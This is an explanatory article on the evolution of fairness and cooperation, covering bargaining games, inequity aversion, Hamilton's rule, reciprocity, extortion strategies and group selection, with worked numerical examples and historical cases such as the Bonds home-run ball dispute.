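# Whether Fairness Is Natural or Necessary, and What the Evolution of Cooperation Implies for Humans and AI

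## Four meanings of the question and the games used to answer it

Fairness concerns how people divide benefits and burdens, whether equally, in proportion to contribution, or by an impartial procedure. Philosophers have long argued over whether it comes from human nature or from convention, and since the 1970s biologists and economists have applied mathematical models of evolution to the question. Some evolutionary theorists argue that fairness is natural to societies, or even necessary, because groups whose members cooperate and treat each other fairly outlast other groups. Critics reply that exploitation spreads in the same way. The dispute now extends to artificial agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to pursue goals, because an argument that applied to every evolving population, or to everything that can reason, would apply to them too.

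On 7 October 2001, Barry Bonds hit his record 73rd home run of the season into the stands in San Francisco. Alex Popov had the ball in his glove for a split second before a crowd of fans buried him, and Patrick Hayashi came out of the pile holding it. Popov sued. Before the ruling, according to the legal website FindLaw, Hayashi was willing to auction the ball and split the proceeds, but Popov turned him down. Anderson (2002) reported for the news agency UPI that Judge Kevin McCarthy found the two claims to be "of equal quality" and ordered the men to sell the ball and divide the money equally. It sold for $450,000, though experts had thought it might bring $1 million. According to a news story in Overlawyered's *Souvenir-ball wrangle* (2003), Hayashi expected to roughly break even after legal fees and taxes.

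Someone who approves of McCarthy's ruling might call an even split the natural answer, or add that no society could do without such rules. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Four claims

- The disposition claim: humans have an evolved disposition to fairness. They care about shares because ancestors who cared left more descendants.
- The selection claim: selection tends to produce fair division in any population, human or not.
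- The survival claim: societies cannot last without fairness.
- The reason claim: fairness binds any social agent that can reason, whatever its history and whatever it happens to want.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. In an imaginary archipelago, every boat has a crew of two and brings home ten fish a day.

Suppose all the islanders descend from a few families who drove out greedy crewmates, and all of them now feel distaste at a six–four split. Then the disposition claim is true. But the distaste may come from an unusual history that selection would not repeat in another population. Islands where the boat's owner takes six anyway, and the deckhand resents it, may last as long as the others. The owner may also be making no mistake in reasoning.

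Without that distaste, the islanders just copy whichever demand brought home the most fish. They end up demanding five each from almost any starting point, and the result doesn't depend on who or what is fishing. The selection claim is true in this case, even though nobody is born caring about shares. A chief who forbids the copying and fixes shares at six and four can still run a prosperous island, and a reasoner need not disapprove of him.

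Or suppose that unequal islands always break up in feuds. If people who grab more do better within each island, selection makes shares more unequal and most islands break up. The few that last have elders who count out the fish and fine anyone who takes a sixth fish, though everyone is inclined to take more. Societies then need fairness to last, even though it comes naturally to no one. A man who is leaving for good tomorrow still makes no mistake in reasoning if he takes six fish.

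The reason claim could hold even where all of that fails. Perhaps anyone who thinks it through must grant that a person with no better claim than his crewmate cannot justify a bigger share. This might be true even on an archipelago where nobody cares, copying leads everywhere to a six-four split, and the custom has lasted a thousand years. In that case the islanders would all be wrong, even though their society would be fine.

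The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, part of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, took a view close to the one in the case of the elders and their fines. He reasoned that an act can be virtuous only if human nature supplies some motive for it other than its virtue, as affection does for looking after a child. He found no such motive for repaying a loan. Self-interest, left alone, produces injustice. Concern for the public is too remote to move most people, and it doesn't apply when the loan was secret. Kindness to the lender fails when the lender is an enemy or a miser. He concluded that the sense of justice arises "artificially, tho' necessarily from education, and human conventions."

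Hume also recognized that "natural" has more than one meaning. He allowed that an invention so obvious and so necessary may count as natural if the word means only what is inseparable from a species. A person who calls fairness natural may therefore be making only the survival claim. Hume was writing about property and debts, however, which are quite different from equal shares. And an evolved dislike of unequal shares, if people have one, would be the kind of natural motive that is missing from his list.

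### Equal, proportional and procedural fairness

"Fair" is ambiguous too. Equal fairness gives each party the same amount. Proportional fairness gives each party a share that matches its contribution, so someone who did three quarters of the work gets three quarters of the proceeds. Procedural fairness requires only that the method of setting the amounts, such as a coin toss or a known rule, treat the parties alike.

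These meanings lead to different results in *Pierson v. Post*, a fox-hunting case that an article from Villanova University treats as an ancestor of the baseball case. Lodowick Post had hunted a fox all day and cornered it when Jesse Pierson, who knew of the chase, killed it and carried it off. Equal shares would have given each man half, and division by contribution would have given Post most of it. New York's highest court gave the whole fox to Pierson because he had captured it, under a rule that would have favored Post equally if he had made the capture. In the baseball case, Popov could point to contribution because, as the law lecturer Peter Charlish notes, nobody disputed that he had touched the ball first. Hayashi relied on a version of "finders keepers". McCarthy could not rank the two claims, and dividing in proportion to equal claims means dividing equally.

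Theorists like that last situation because it is simple. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes two people dividing a chocolate cake. The cake is a windfall, neither person has any special claim to it, and it will spoil if they cannot agree. Results about such a cake concern equal fairness and offer little guidance on how to pay a crew when one member owns the boat.

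Fairness also differs from cooperation, which means acting so that others benefit, however the benefits are divided. A boat owner and a deckhand who would each catch one fish alone may catch ten together. If the owner keeps eight, the deckhand still doubles his catch, and the two have cooperated on unfair terms. McCarthy's ruling is the reverse case, an even division between two men who had not cooperated. Altruism, as biologists use the term, is behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic, though it has divided nothing. A fisherman who takes five of the ten fish may be entirely fair without being altruistic, since he ends up with more than he would have caught alone.

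### Games of division

In the Nash demand game two players each name a share of some good without knowing what the other will name. If the demands fit within the whole, each gets what he asked for. If they do not, both get nothing. With ten fish, and only three possible demands to keep the table small, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

| | Other demands 4 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 6 |
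|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Demand 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Demand 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Five each looks like the obvious answer, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Demands of five and five are a Nash equilibrium, but so are six and four, and in the full game so is any pair of demands that adds up to ten, such as nine and one.

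The economist John Harsanyi proposed something like having each player choose a division before learning which side of it he will be on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this does not single out the even split. Someone with an equal chance of getting *p* fish or 10 − *p* fish expects five on average, whatever *p* is, so if players care only about the average amount, nine–one is as good as five–five. The procedure can therefore support the reason claim only if players care about something else, such as risk or the standing of the other person.

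The ultimatum game gives one player the first move. A proposer offers a split and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The dictator game removes the reply, so the first player simply decides. For an offer of $2 out of $10:

| | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, responder accepts | $8 | $2 |
| Ultimatum game, responder rejects | $0 | $0 |
| Dictator game | $8 | $2 |

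If both players in the ultimatum game want only money, the responder accepts any positive sum, and the proposer, knowing this, offers almost nothing. In practice, people often reject low offers. A proposer who makes a generous offer may be fair-minded or may only fear rejection. Researchers therefore pair the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer, so fear of rejection cannot explain giving.

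### A taste for equal shares

The economists Ernst Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned the rejection of low offers into a formula. They proposed that some people are inequity averse, meaning willing to give up money to avoid having less, or more, than another person. For two players, where *x* is a player's own money and *y* is the other's, the player's utility is

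U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The α term is the pain of being behind, and the β term is the discomfort of being ahead. At most one of them is active at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since being behind hurts at least as much, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1, he would throw a dollar away just to shrink his lead, which they thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

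In *Distribution*, Collins uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 for a $10 game. If a responder with these values is offered $2, the proposer keeps $8, a gap of $6. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0 because both get nothing, so the responder rejects. At $3 the gap is $4, accepting is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the responder accepts. The break-even offer is $2.50. More generally, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is always less than half. This threshold is 20 percent of the money for α = 1/3 and 30 percent for α = 0.75.

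Inequity aversion differs from generosity. A responder who simply valued every extra dollar the proposer received would accept $2, because rejecting it costs them both money. An inequity-averse responder rejects the offer, destroying the full $10, so that the proposer doesn't end up with more than they do.

The formula has two limits. It uses the equal split as its reference point because participants in a laboratory arrive as strangers and draw their roles at random, which is not true of owners and deckhands. It also includes pure self-interest as the special case where α and β are both zero, so a researcher who picks the two numbers after seeing the data can always fit the data at least as well as the selfish model does. A good fit obtained this way is weak evidence for the formula.

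A taste for equality also does not guarantee equal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if several proposers bid for one responder, who can only accept or reject the highest bid, the responder gets everything, however strongly all of them dislike inequality. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each would rather outbid the others and have some of the inequality favour him. The disposition claim could therefore be true of everyone in a market where the divisions are as unequal as possible.

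### Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation

In evolutionary models, each individual has a strategy, interacts with others, and receives payoffs. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and the players don't need to reason. The payoff may be offspring, or it may be money or fish, in which case strategies spread because people copy whoever does well. The same mathematics therefore applies to both genes and customs.

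The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy: one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write π(A | B) for the payoff to A when it meets B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, one of two conditions holds:

- π(S | S) > π(M | S), so that the newcomer does worse against the majority; or
- π(S | S) = π(M | S) and π(S | M) > π(M | M), so that the newcomer ties against the majority but does worse when it meets its own kind.

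Demanding five fish is stable. When everyone else demands five, a person who also demands five gets 5, anyone who demands less gets less, and anyone who demands more gets nothing. This seems to support the selection claim, but a population in which two thirds demand four and one third demand six is also stable. The fours always get 4. The sixes get 6 when they meet a four, which happens two thirds of the time, and nothing otherwise, so they also average 4. A newcomer who demands five succeeds only against the fours and averages about 3.3, so he dies out. Everyone in this mixture averages one fish fewer than under equal division, so a stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one.

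The remaining game concerns cooperation. In the donation form of the prisoner's dilemma, which Martin Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, takes as standard, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, and a defector pays and gives nothing. The payoffs to the row player, with figures for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets, are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
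|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| Defect | b (3) | 0 (0) |

Two cooperators do better than two defectors, but a player always saves *c* by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defection is evolutionarily stable because, among defectors, a defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −*c*. The rules give two cooperators the same amount and leave them nothing to divide, so explaining how cooperation spreads in this game doesn't explain who would get what if the gains could be split unevenly.

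The replicator equation turns the comparison of payoffs into a rate of change. If *p* is the share of the population using a strategy, then

dp/dt = p × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population)

Some versions of the replicator equation also divide by the average payoff, which alters the speed of change but not its direction. The equation can only change the shares of strategies already present, so a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way until somebody defects. Its results can also differ from those of the test for evolutionary stability. In the ultimatum game, rejecting low offers never earns more than accepting them and sometimes earns less. Such strategies cannot be evolutionarily stable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the replicator equation need not eliminate them.

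For the donation game, suppose individuals meet at random and a share *p* of them cooperate. Everyone then receives *pb* on average, cooperators and defectors alike. Cooperators also pay *c*, so they net pb − c, and the population average is pb − pc. Putting these into the equation gives

dp/dt = −c · p · (1 − p)

which is negative whenever both types are present. Cooperators dwindle towards nothing. The benefit *b* has dropped out altogether: with random meetings, making help ten times more valuable does not slow the decline, because defectors receive the help as often as cooperators do.

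## How helping others can pay an individual

When individuals meet at random, cooperation dies out, because defectors receive as much help as cooperators do. It can spread if cooperators receive help more often than defectors do. This can happen when individuals help relatives, when they help partners who will help them back, or when third parties hear about the help and reward it.

### Helping relatives

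A gene that makes parents feed their young can spread even if the feeding wears the parents out, because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. The biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) that a full sibling has the same chance of carrying one. Relatedness, written *r*, is roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of a given gene through shared ancestry. It is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

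Suppose the gene makes its bearer pay a cost *c* to give a relative a benefit *b*, both measured in offspring. The gene loses copies in proportion to *c* and gains them in proportion to *b*, discounted by the chance that the relative carries it. It spreads if

rb > c

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping a relative when the benefit to the relative (b), multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the cost to the helper (c). With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favors helping a full sibling, because half of 3 is 1.5, but not a half-sibling (0.75) or a cousin (0.375). In Hamilton's model, anyone would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins, but not to save a single relative. The model assumes slow selection and does not cover new mutations, which a sibling may lack.

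This works only if the help goes to relatives. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton gathered evidence on how animals direct help to their kin. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks are starting to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognize their young within four days. Noddies, which nest in trees where chicks cannot wander, never learn to recognize theirs. Animals that settle near where they were born can help kin without recognizing them, because their neighbours are often relatives. Some evidence went the other way, such as emperor penguins that have lost a chick and seem eager to foster another bird's.

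The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives sterile ants and bees as an extreme example of altruism, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives tending the queen and her young. Hamilton proposed an explanation based on relatedness, though he found the evidence at the time somewhat contrary to it on some points.

His model also covers taking, which matters more for fairness. In the model, selection favours taking from a full sibling whenever the taker can use at least half of what the sibling loses. If one individual's loss is exactly the other's gain, selection never favours giving and always favours taking, except between clones. The model measures gains and losses in offspring, however, and a tenth fish adds less to a well-fed man's reproductive prospects than a first fish adds to his hungry brother's. Suppose a man controls ten fish, and reproductive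 success rises with the square root of the fish eaten. If his brother's success counts half as much as his own, the best split maximizes √x + ½√(10 − x), where *x* is his own share. He should therefore keep eight fish and give his brother two, while an equal split would be best only if they were clones.

### Helping partners who help back

Kin selection cannot explain why a fisherman helps a crewmate who is no relation. The biologist Robert Trivers took up such cases in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). As Stevens and Duque (2016) summarize his argument, an act that costs the helper now can pay over a series of meetings if the recipient returns it. (Despite the title, this is not altruism in the strict biological sense, because the helper comes out ahead.)

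To see when this works, let two players repeat the donation game, with a probability *w* after each round that they will meet again. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A player using the strategy called tit-for-tat helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last. Using the payoffs from which Nowak starts, the totals for the row player are:

| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
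|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Always defect | b | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. A defector who meets one of them collects *b* once and nothing afterwards. Among tit-for-tat players, then, defecting fails to pay if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to

w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again, w, must exceed one third for tit-for-tat to earn more than defection against a tit-for-tat player. At w = 1/2, the players average two rounds, and tit-for-tat earns 4 while a defector earns 3. At w = 1/5, they average only 1.25 rounds, and tit-for-tat earns 2.5 while a defector still earns 3.

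The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, since it defects only after the partner has. It won on its total score across many matches, which depended on the other strategies entered.

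Axelrod next worked out mathematically how reciprocity could get started among defectors, and he invited Hamilton to develop the biological side with him. Getting started is difficult because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses *c* in the first round with each partner and gets nothing back. A small cluster of tit-for-tat players can be enough to start it. If pairs play ten rounds on average and meet at random, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once it makes up more than one eighteenth of the population. If pairs play only two rounds on average, it must make up more than half.

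Even an established pair can stop cooperating if both know which round will be the last. Neither can respond to a defection in that round, so both defect in it whatever happened earlier. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this problem.

Mistakes also damage cooperation between tit-for-tat players. If one defects by accident, the other copies the defection and they go on retaliating. Generous tit-for-tat can end the retaliation by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is two thirds in the running example. In a long game, forgiving more often than that would let a constant defector average more than the 2 per round that cooperators earn.

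### Helping people with a good name

People also help strangers whom they never expect to see again. Others may repay the help if they learn of it, which is called indirect reciprocity. Suppose that every meeting brings together new partners, and that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Let *q* be the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Among cooperators, a cooperator gets b − c per meeting. A defector gets help only from those who don't know about him, which is worth b(1 − q). Cooperators do better if

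q > c/b

With the usual numbers, people must know more than a third of the reputations they need.

Indirect reciprocity requires a lot of information, because each person has to keep track of dealings he took no part in. Language makes that far easier. Simple forms of indirect reciprocity occur in other animals, but only humans seem to use it in its full complexity. Observers can also misread what they see. If a cooperator refuses to help a known cheat, a passer-by who doesn't know the background may take the cooperator for a cheat too.

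The formula also doesn't specify what counts as good conduct. On an island where the boat's owner takes six of the ten fish and the deckhand gets four, neighbours might gossip about a deckhand who demands five and refuse to help him when his nets tear. Their gossip would then keep the six–four split in place.

### Unequal terms that last

When both players in the donation game help every time, they gain equally. Repeated play also allows unequal arrangements. Suppose A helps in every round and B only in every second round. A gives up 1 each time and receives 3 half the time, so he averages 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 per round. B receives 3 each time and gives up 1 half the time, so he averages 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. B gains five times as much as A, but both do better than the 0 they would get if neither helped.

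Suppose A and B each keep to this pattern as long as the other does, and stop helping for good after any departure from it. A is most tempted to quit in a round when B helps, because he could then gain 3 without helping. But he would get nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is 0.9, keeping to the pattern is worth about 5.8 to him from that round on, so he does better by continuing. B has even less reason to quit.

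This is an instance of the folk theorem, named that because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than he could guarantee himself without the other's cooperation. In the running example, B could cut his help to just over a third of the rounds and still leave A with a small gain.

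Inequality makes the arrangement more fragile. With the same threat to stop helping, A and B can sustain equal help whenever the chance of another round is above one third, but A's poor terms require a chance of about 0.77. Someone who gains little from a relationship must expect it to last a long time for staying to be worthwhile, and he may leave sooner if a better partner is available. Reciprocity works best in long relationships, but it can also sustain the most unequal terms there.

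### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can impose unequal terms in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines extortion strategies as those that guarantee that a player's surplus exceeds the other's by a fixed percentage.

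For the running example, one such rule is to help with probability 0.6 if the partner helped in the previous round, and never to help if he defected. If the partner helps in a fraction *f* of all rounds, the extortioner helps in 0.6*f* of them. The extortioner then averages 3*f* − 0.6*f* = 2.4*f* and his partner averages 1.8*f* − *f* = 0.8*f*, a ratio of three to one whatever the partner does. The partner can raise his own payoff only by helping more, and if he helps every time he gets 0.8 while the extortioner gets 2.4. Raising the 0.6 to 1 turns the rule into tit-for-tat, which *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* describes as the limiting case where the extortion factor is 1.

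Whether extortion would evolve depends on whom the extortioners meet. These are the row player's average payoffs per round in an endless game:

| | Other extorts | Other always helps | Other plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Always help | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Extortioners prosper among people who help unconditionally. But when they meet each other or tit-for-tat players, each lapse leads to another until nobody helps. In a population of extortioners, a newcomer who always helps earns 0.8 while the rest earn nothing from one another, so extortion cannot stay dominant.

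Later work reached the same conclusion for much larger sets of strategies. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that the wider class that includes extortion is not evolutionarily stable and evolves into less coercive strategies. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that extortion fails unless the population is very small, and that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. Tiny populations are an exception because, when there are only two players, selection favors the one who earns more, even if both do badly.

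This gives the selection claim some support, with exceptions. The 2012 instability paper also found that such strategies can be stable, and can exploit others, if the players using them recognize one another, since extortioners can then avoid extorting each other. *The Evolution of Extortion* found that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, and suggested that host species could use it to enslave the organisms living inside them. Hosts would play only against those organisms, not each other, so they would never receive the zero in the table's top left corner, which ruined the extortioners.

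People also sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired people with computer players. When the games were long enough and the participants knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Participants might have resisted another person more stubbornly.

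Someone who refuses to give in loses 0.8, but the extortioner loses 2.4, much as a responder in the ultimatum game gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. They can do so only if the extortioner can change his behavior and has a reason to. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* points to a case where he may have little reason to change, because he earns a bonus for outdoing his partner.

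### Who can take part

Among both fishermen and artificial agents, direct reciprocity depends on continuing contact with the same partner, and indirect reciprocity depends on continuing contact within a community whose members learn how others have behaved. Partners must also be identifiable, because a defector who can change his name after every round can keep finding people willing to help him once.

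Each partner also needs something to offer. Suppose a deckhand has hurt his back, and his help is now worth only 0.8 to an unrelated crewmate, who gives up 1 to help him. The crewmate would lose 0.2 per round even if the deckhand returned every favour, so direct reciprocity gives him no reason to help, however likely they are to meet again. If the two were full brothers, and the crewmate's help were still worth 3 to the deckhand, Hamilton's rule would favour helping even with no return.

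## How competition between groups can favour fairness inside them

A man who looks after an injured, unrelated crewmate gains nothing through kinship or reciprocity, but his island may still gain. If islanders who care for one another hold off raiders better than their neighbours do, their habits may spread as their island prospers and others fall. This is the core of the argument that fair groups outlast unfair ones.

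### Darwin's tribes

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined two tribes competing for the same country. If one had more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members" who warned and defended each other, it would conquer the other, and later lose to a third tribe with still more of these qualities. In this way, he thought, the social and moral virtues would slowly spread through the world.

Darwin also saw the difficulty that the men readiest to die for their comrades would on average leave fewer children than selfish and treacherous men in the same tribe. He wrote that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over his fellow tribesmen, although it gives his tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. To explain how the virtues first became common inside a tribe, he turned to motives close to direct and indirect reciprocity. People learn that help usually brings help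 in return, and they love praise and dread blame.

Darwin expected patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy to help tribes defeat others, but he didn't include fair sharing. He rated obedience highly because he thought any government was better than none. A tribe whose chief keeps most of the meat could have all five qualities. His argument explains why winning tribes would be fair only if fair division itself makes a tribe stronger or protects the people whose virtues make it stronger.

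### Losing in every group and gaining overall

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used an example to show how a trait can become less common within every group and still spread overall. Gildenhuys (2003) reprints their numbers in *The Evolution of Altruism*. There are two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. Without altruism, everyone would have 10 offspring. Each altruist has 1 fewer so that the other members of its group can have 5 more between them.

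| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

In each group, the non-altruists have about one more offspring each than the altruists, so the altruists' share of the group falls. Their share of the total population rises, because the group with most of the altruists grows faster.

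An equation by George Price separates the two effects. Let *p* be the share of altruists in a group, *d* the change in that share within the group over one generation, *W* the average number of offspring per member, and W̄ the average of *W* over the whole population. For groups of equal size,

change in the overall share = Cov(W, p)/W̄ + E(W · d)/W̄

The first term is the covariance between a group's share of altruists and its growth, so it is positive when groups with more altruists grow faster. The second is the average change in that share inside groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more. In the example, the groups average 10.8 and 13.2 offspring, against 12 for the whole population. The first group's share of altruists is 0.3 below the population average and its average offspring is 1.2 below, while the second group is above by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.3 × 1.2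 = 0.36, and dividing by 12 gives a gain of 3 percentage points. Losses inside the groups take away 1.4 points, so the altruists' share of the whole population rises by 1.6 points.

The equation is true of any population by definition, so it cannot show that altruism ever spread in this way. It only identifies what researchers have to measure: how much groups differ, how much those differences affect growth, and how much altruists lose within their own groups.

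### Why the groups must keep differing

Suppose the two groups never mix, and the same rules apply in every generation. The altruists' overall share rises as the second group comes to dominate the population, and peaks at about 59 percent after eight generations. But their share within the second group falls throughout. By the seventeenth generation, their overall share is back to about half, and it then keeps falling towards zero.

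For altruism to keep spreading, groups have to re-form so that altruists end up mostly with other altruists. Mixing everyone together and dividing them again at random doesn't do this. If each new group is half altruists, the two groups grow equally fast and the first term of the equation is zero. The altruists' share then drops from 50 percent to about 48 in one generation.

The economist Samuel Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, models how this could happen when a large group splits. A departing leader wants followers like himself. He chooses some people based on their past behaviour and picks the rest at random. If half of the original group are altruists, an altruistic leader must judge correctly in 60 percent of cases and guess in the others to get the 80–20 division in Sober and Wilson's example. If he can judge only 10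 percent, the two new groups differ no more than random groups of 100 would.

Real groups split unevenly, though usually along family lines. When Yanomamo villages in the Amazon divide, close kin stay together and leave more distant kin behind. Bowles cites an estimate that splits of this kind account for about two thirds of the genetic difference among South American tribes.

### Is this selection between groups at all?

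In the 1960s Maynard Smith and the biologist George Williams attacked the idea that organisms evolve to act for the good of their groups. One objection is that migration between groups keeps them genetically similar, so the first term in Price's equation is usually too small to outweigh the second. Sober and Wilson's groups, at 20 and 80 percent, differ far more than most neighbouring groups in nature.

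Gildenhuys instead objects to Sober and Wilson's interpretation, in which opposing forces act on groups and on individuals. He points out that their calculation uses only the offspring of altruists and non-altruists in each place, and never a value for the fitness of a group. The groups themselves have no offspring, since they dissolve and re-form. In his view, altruism simply has different effects depending on which other individuals are present.

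The right-hand column of the table supports him. Across the whole population, altruists average 12.38 offspring and non-altruists 11.62, so altruism spreads. Altruists do better because 68 percent of the other members of an altruist's group are also altruists, compared with 32 percent for a non-altruist. The difference, about 0.35, corresponds to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives 1.77, which exceeds the cost of 1.

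Hamilton accepted this wider reading of his rule. Skyrms (2002) quotes him writing in 1975 that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related or because they recognize one another. The two methods of accounting agree about which traits spread, at least in models like this one, so the dispute over names doesn't resolve any question about fairness. Under both, altruism spreads only if altruists benefit other altruists more often than they would by chance. Whether human groups ever differed enough for that is an empirical question.

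### How sharing protects altruists

Competition between groups favours altruism more strongly when altruists lose less within their own group. Bowles argues that human customs reduced those losses. Foragers share food beyond the immediate family and restrain people who try to dominate. Monogamy limits differences in how many children men have. Such practices are called levelling because they narrow differences in success within a group.

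Bowles models levelling as a tax. Each member gives up a fraction *t* of his gains, and the group divides the proceeds equally. An altruist who loses *c* by helping others then ends up only (1 − *t*)*c* behind his neighbours. If Sober and Wilson's groups shared two thirds of everything, the loss inside groups would shrink from 1.4 points to about 0.5. The gain from faster growth would stay at 3 points, because sharing moves offspring around within a group without changing the total.

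His model also makes life harder for altruists in one respect. The land is full, so a thriving group has nowhere to put extra children unless it takes territory from another. Altruists can therefore spread only by helping their group to survive contests in which the loser disappears and the winner takes over its site. In large groups, altruism spreads if

(1 − t)c < 2kλ · F/(1 − F)

Here *k* is the chance of a contest in each generation, and λ measures how much altruists improve their group's odds of surviving one. *F* is the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups. It would be 0 if all groups were alike and 1 if each group were uniform and different from the rest. In Sober and Wilson's example, it is 0.36.

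Bowles collected 13 estimates of *F* for recent foragers and found a median of 0.076. The geneticist Sewall Wright had guessed 0.02. From food-sharing studies Bowles took *t* to be about two thirds, and from evidence on conflict he put *k* at one contest every seven generations. He had no way to measure λ. One of the two values he tried, 1/2, means that a group made up wholly of altruists survives three contests in four and a group with none survives one in four. With that value, the formula gives these limits on the cost of altruism, as a percentage of an individual's normal number of offspring:

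| Source of the value of F | F | Limit with no sharing | Limit with two thirds shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung bands in southern Africa | 0.007 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Wright's guess | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Median of the 13 estimates | 0.076 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Native Siberian populations | 0.170 | 2.9% | 8.8% |

Sharing two thirds of everything triples the limit in every row. In groups of 32, which Bowles thought more realistic, altruists get back a noticeable part of the benefit they provide to the group. At that size, a 5 percent loss to the altruist passes the test at the median value of *F*.

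The low *F* for the !Kung comes from bands that belong to one ethnic and linguistic group. Bowles expected most contests to be between bands from different ethnic or linguistic groups, which differ more genetically. If early humans fought mainly with close neighbours, the top rows are more realistic and the mechanism is weak.

Levelling is the most important part of the model for this argument because it brings in fair shares. A custom of dividing food equally keeps brave and generous people from falling far behind, and a group with more of them is more likely to survive. Darwin's account lacked this step. The step works only if fairness means equal shares. If each hunter kept what he brought in, which is one version of proportional fairness, the tax *t* would be 0 and altruists would bear the full loss from their altruism. Equal sharing also protects idlers, because it helps anyone who has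 less, whatever the reason.

The model doesn't explain where levelling comes from. Bowles treats it as a convention that each member has an interest in following, and asks how it would affect altruism. In Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd thought it fair to credit levelling with keeping altruism stable among humans, but doubted that anyone could yet say whether it explained how altruism began.

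### How often early groups fought

Competition between groups can favour fairness inside them only if contests are frequent. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), Bowles gathered evidence from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources, in which war accounted for about 14 percent of deaths on average. He counted ambushes and revenge killings by coalitions as war, and thought pitched battles were unusual.

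The share of deaths attributed to war varies widely between sites. It is 46 percent at one burial site in Nubia, 3 percent at another nearby, and zero at a site in Niger. Bowles acknowledges that archaeologists may be more likely to study and publish evidence of violence, which would make the average too high. But war deaths can also be undercounted. Army surgeons in the American Indian Wars found that fewer than a third of arrows struck bone, so many killings would leave no trace on a skeleton.

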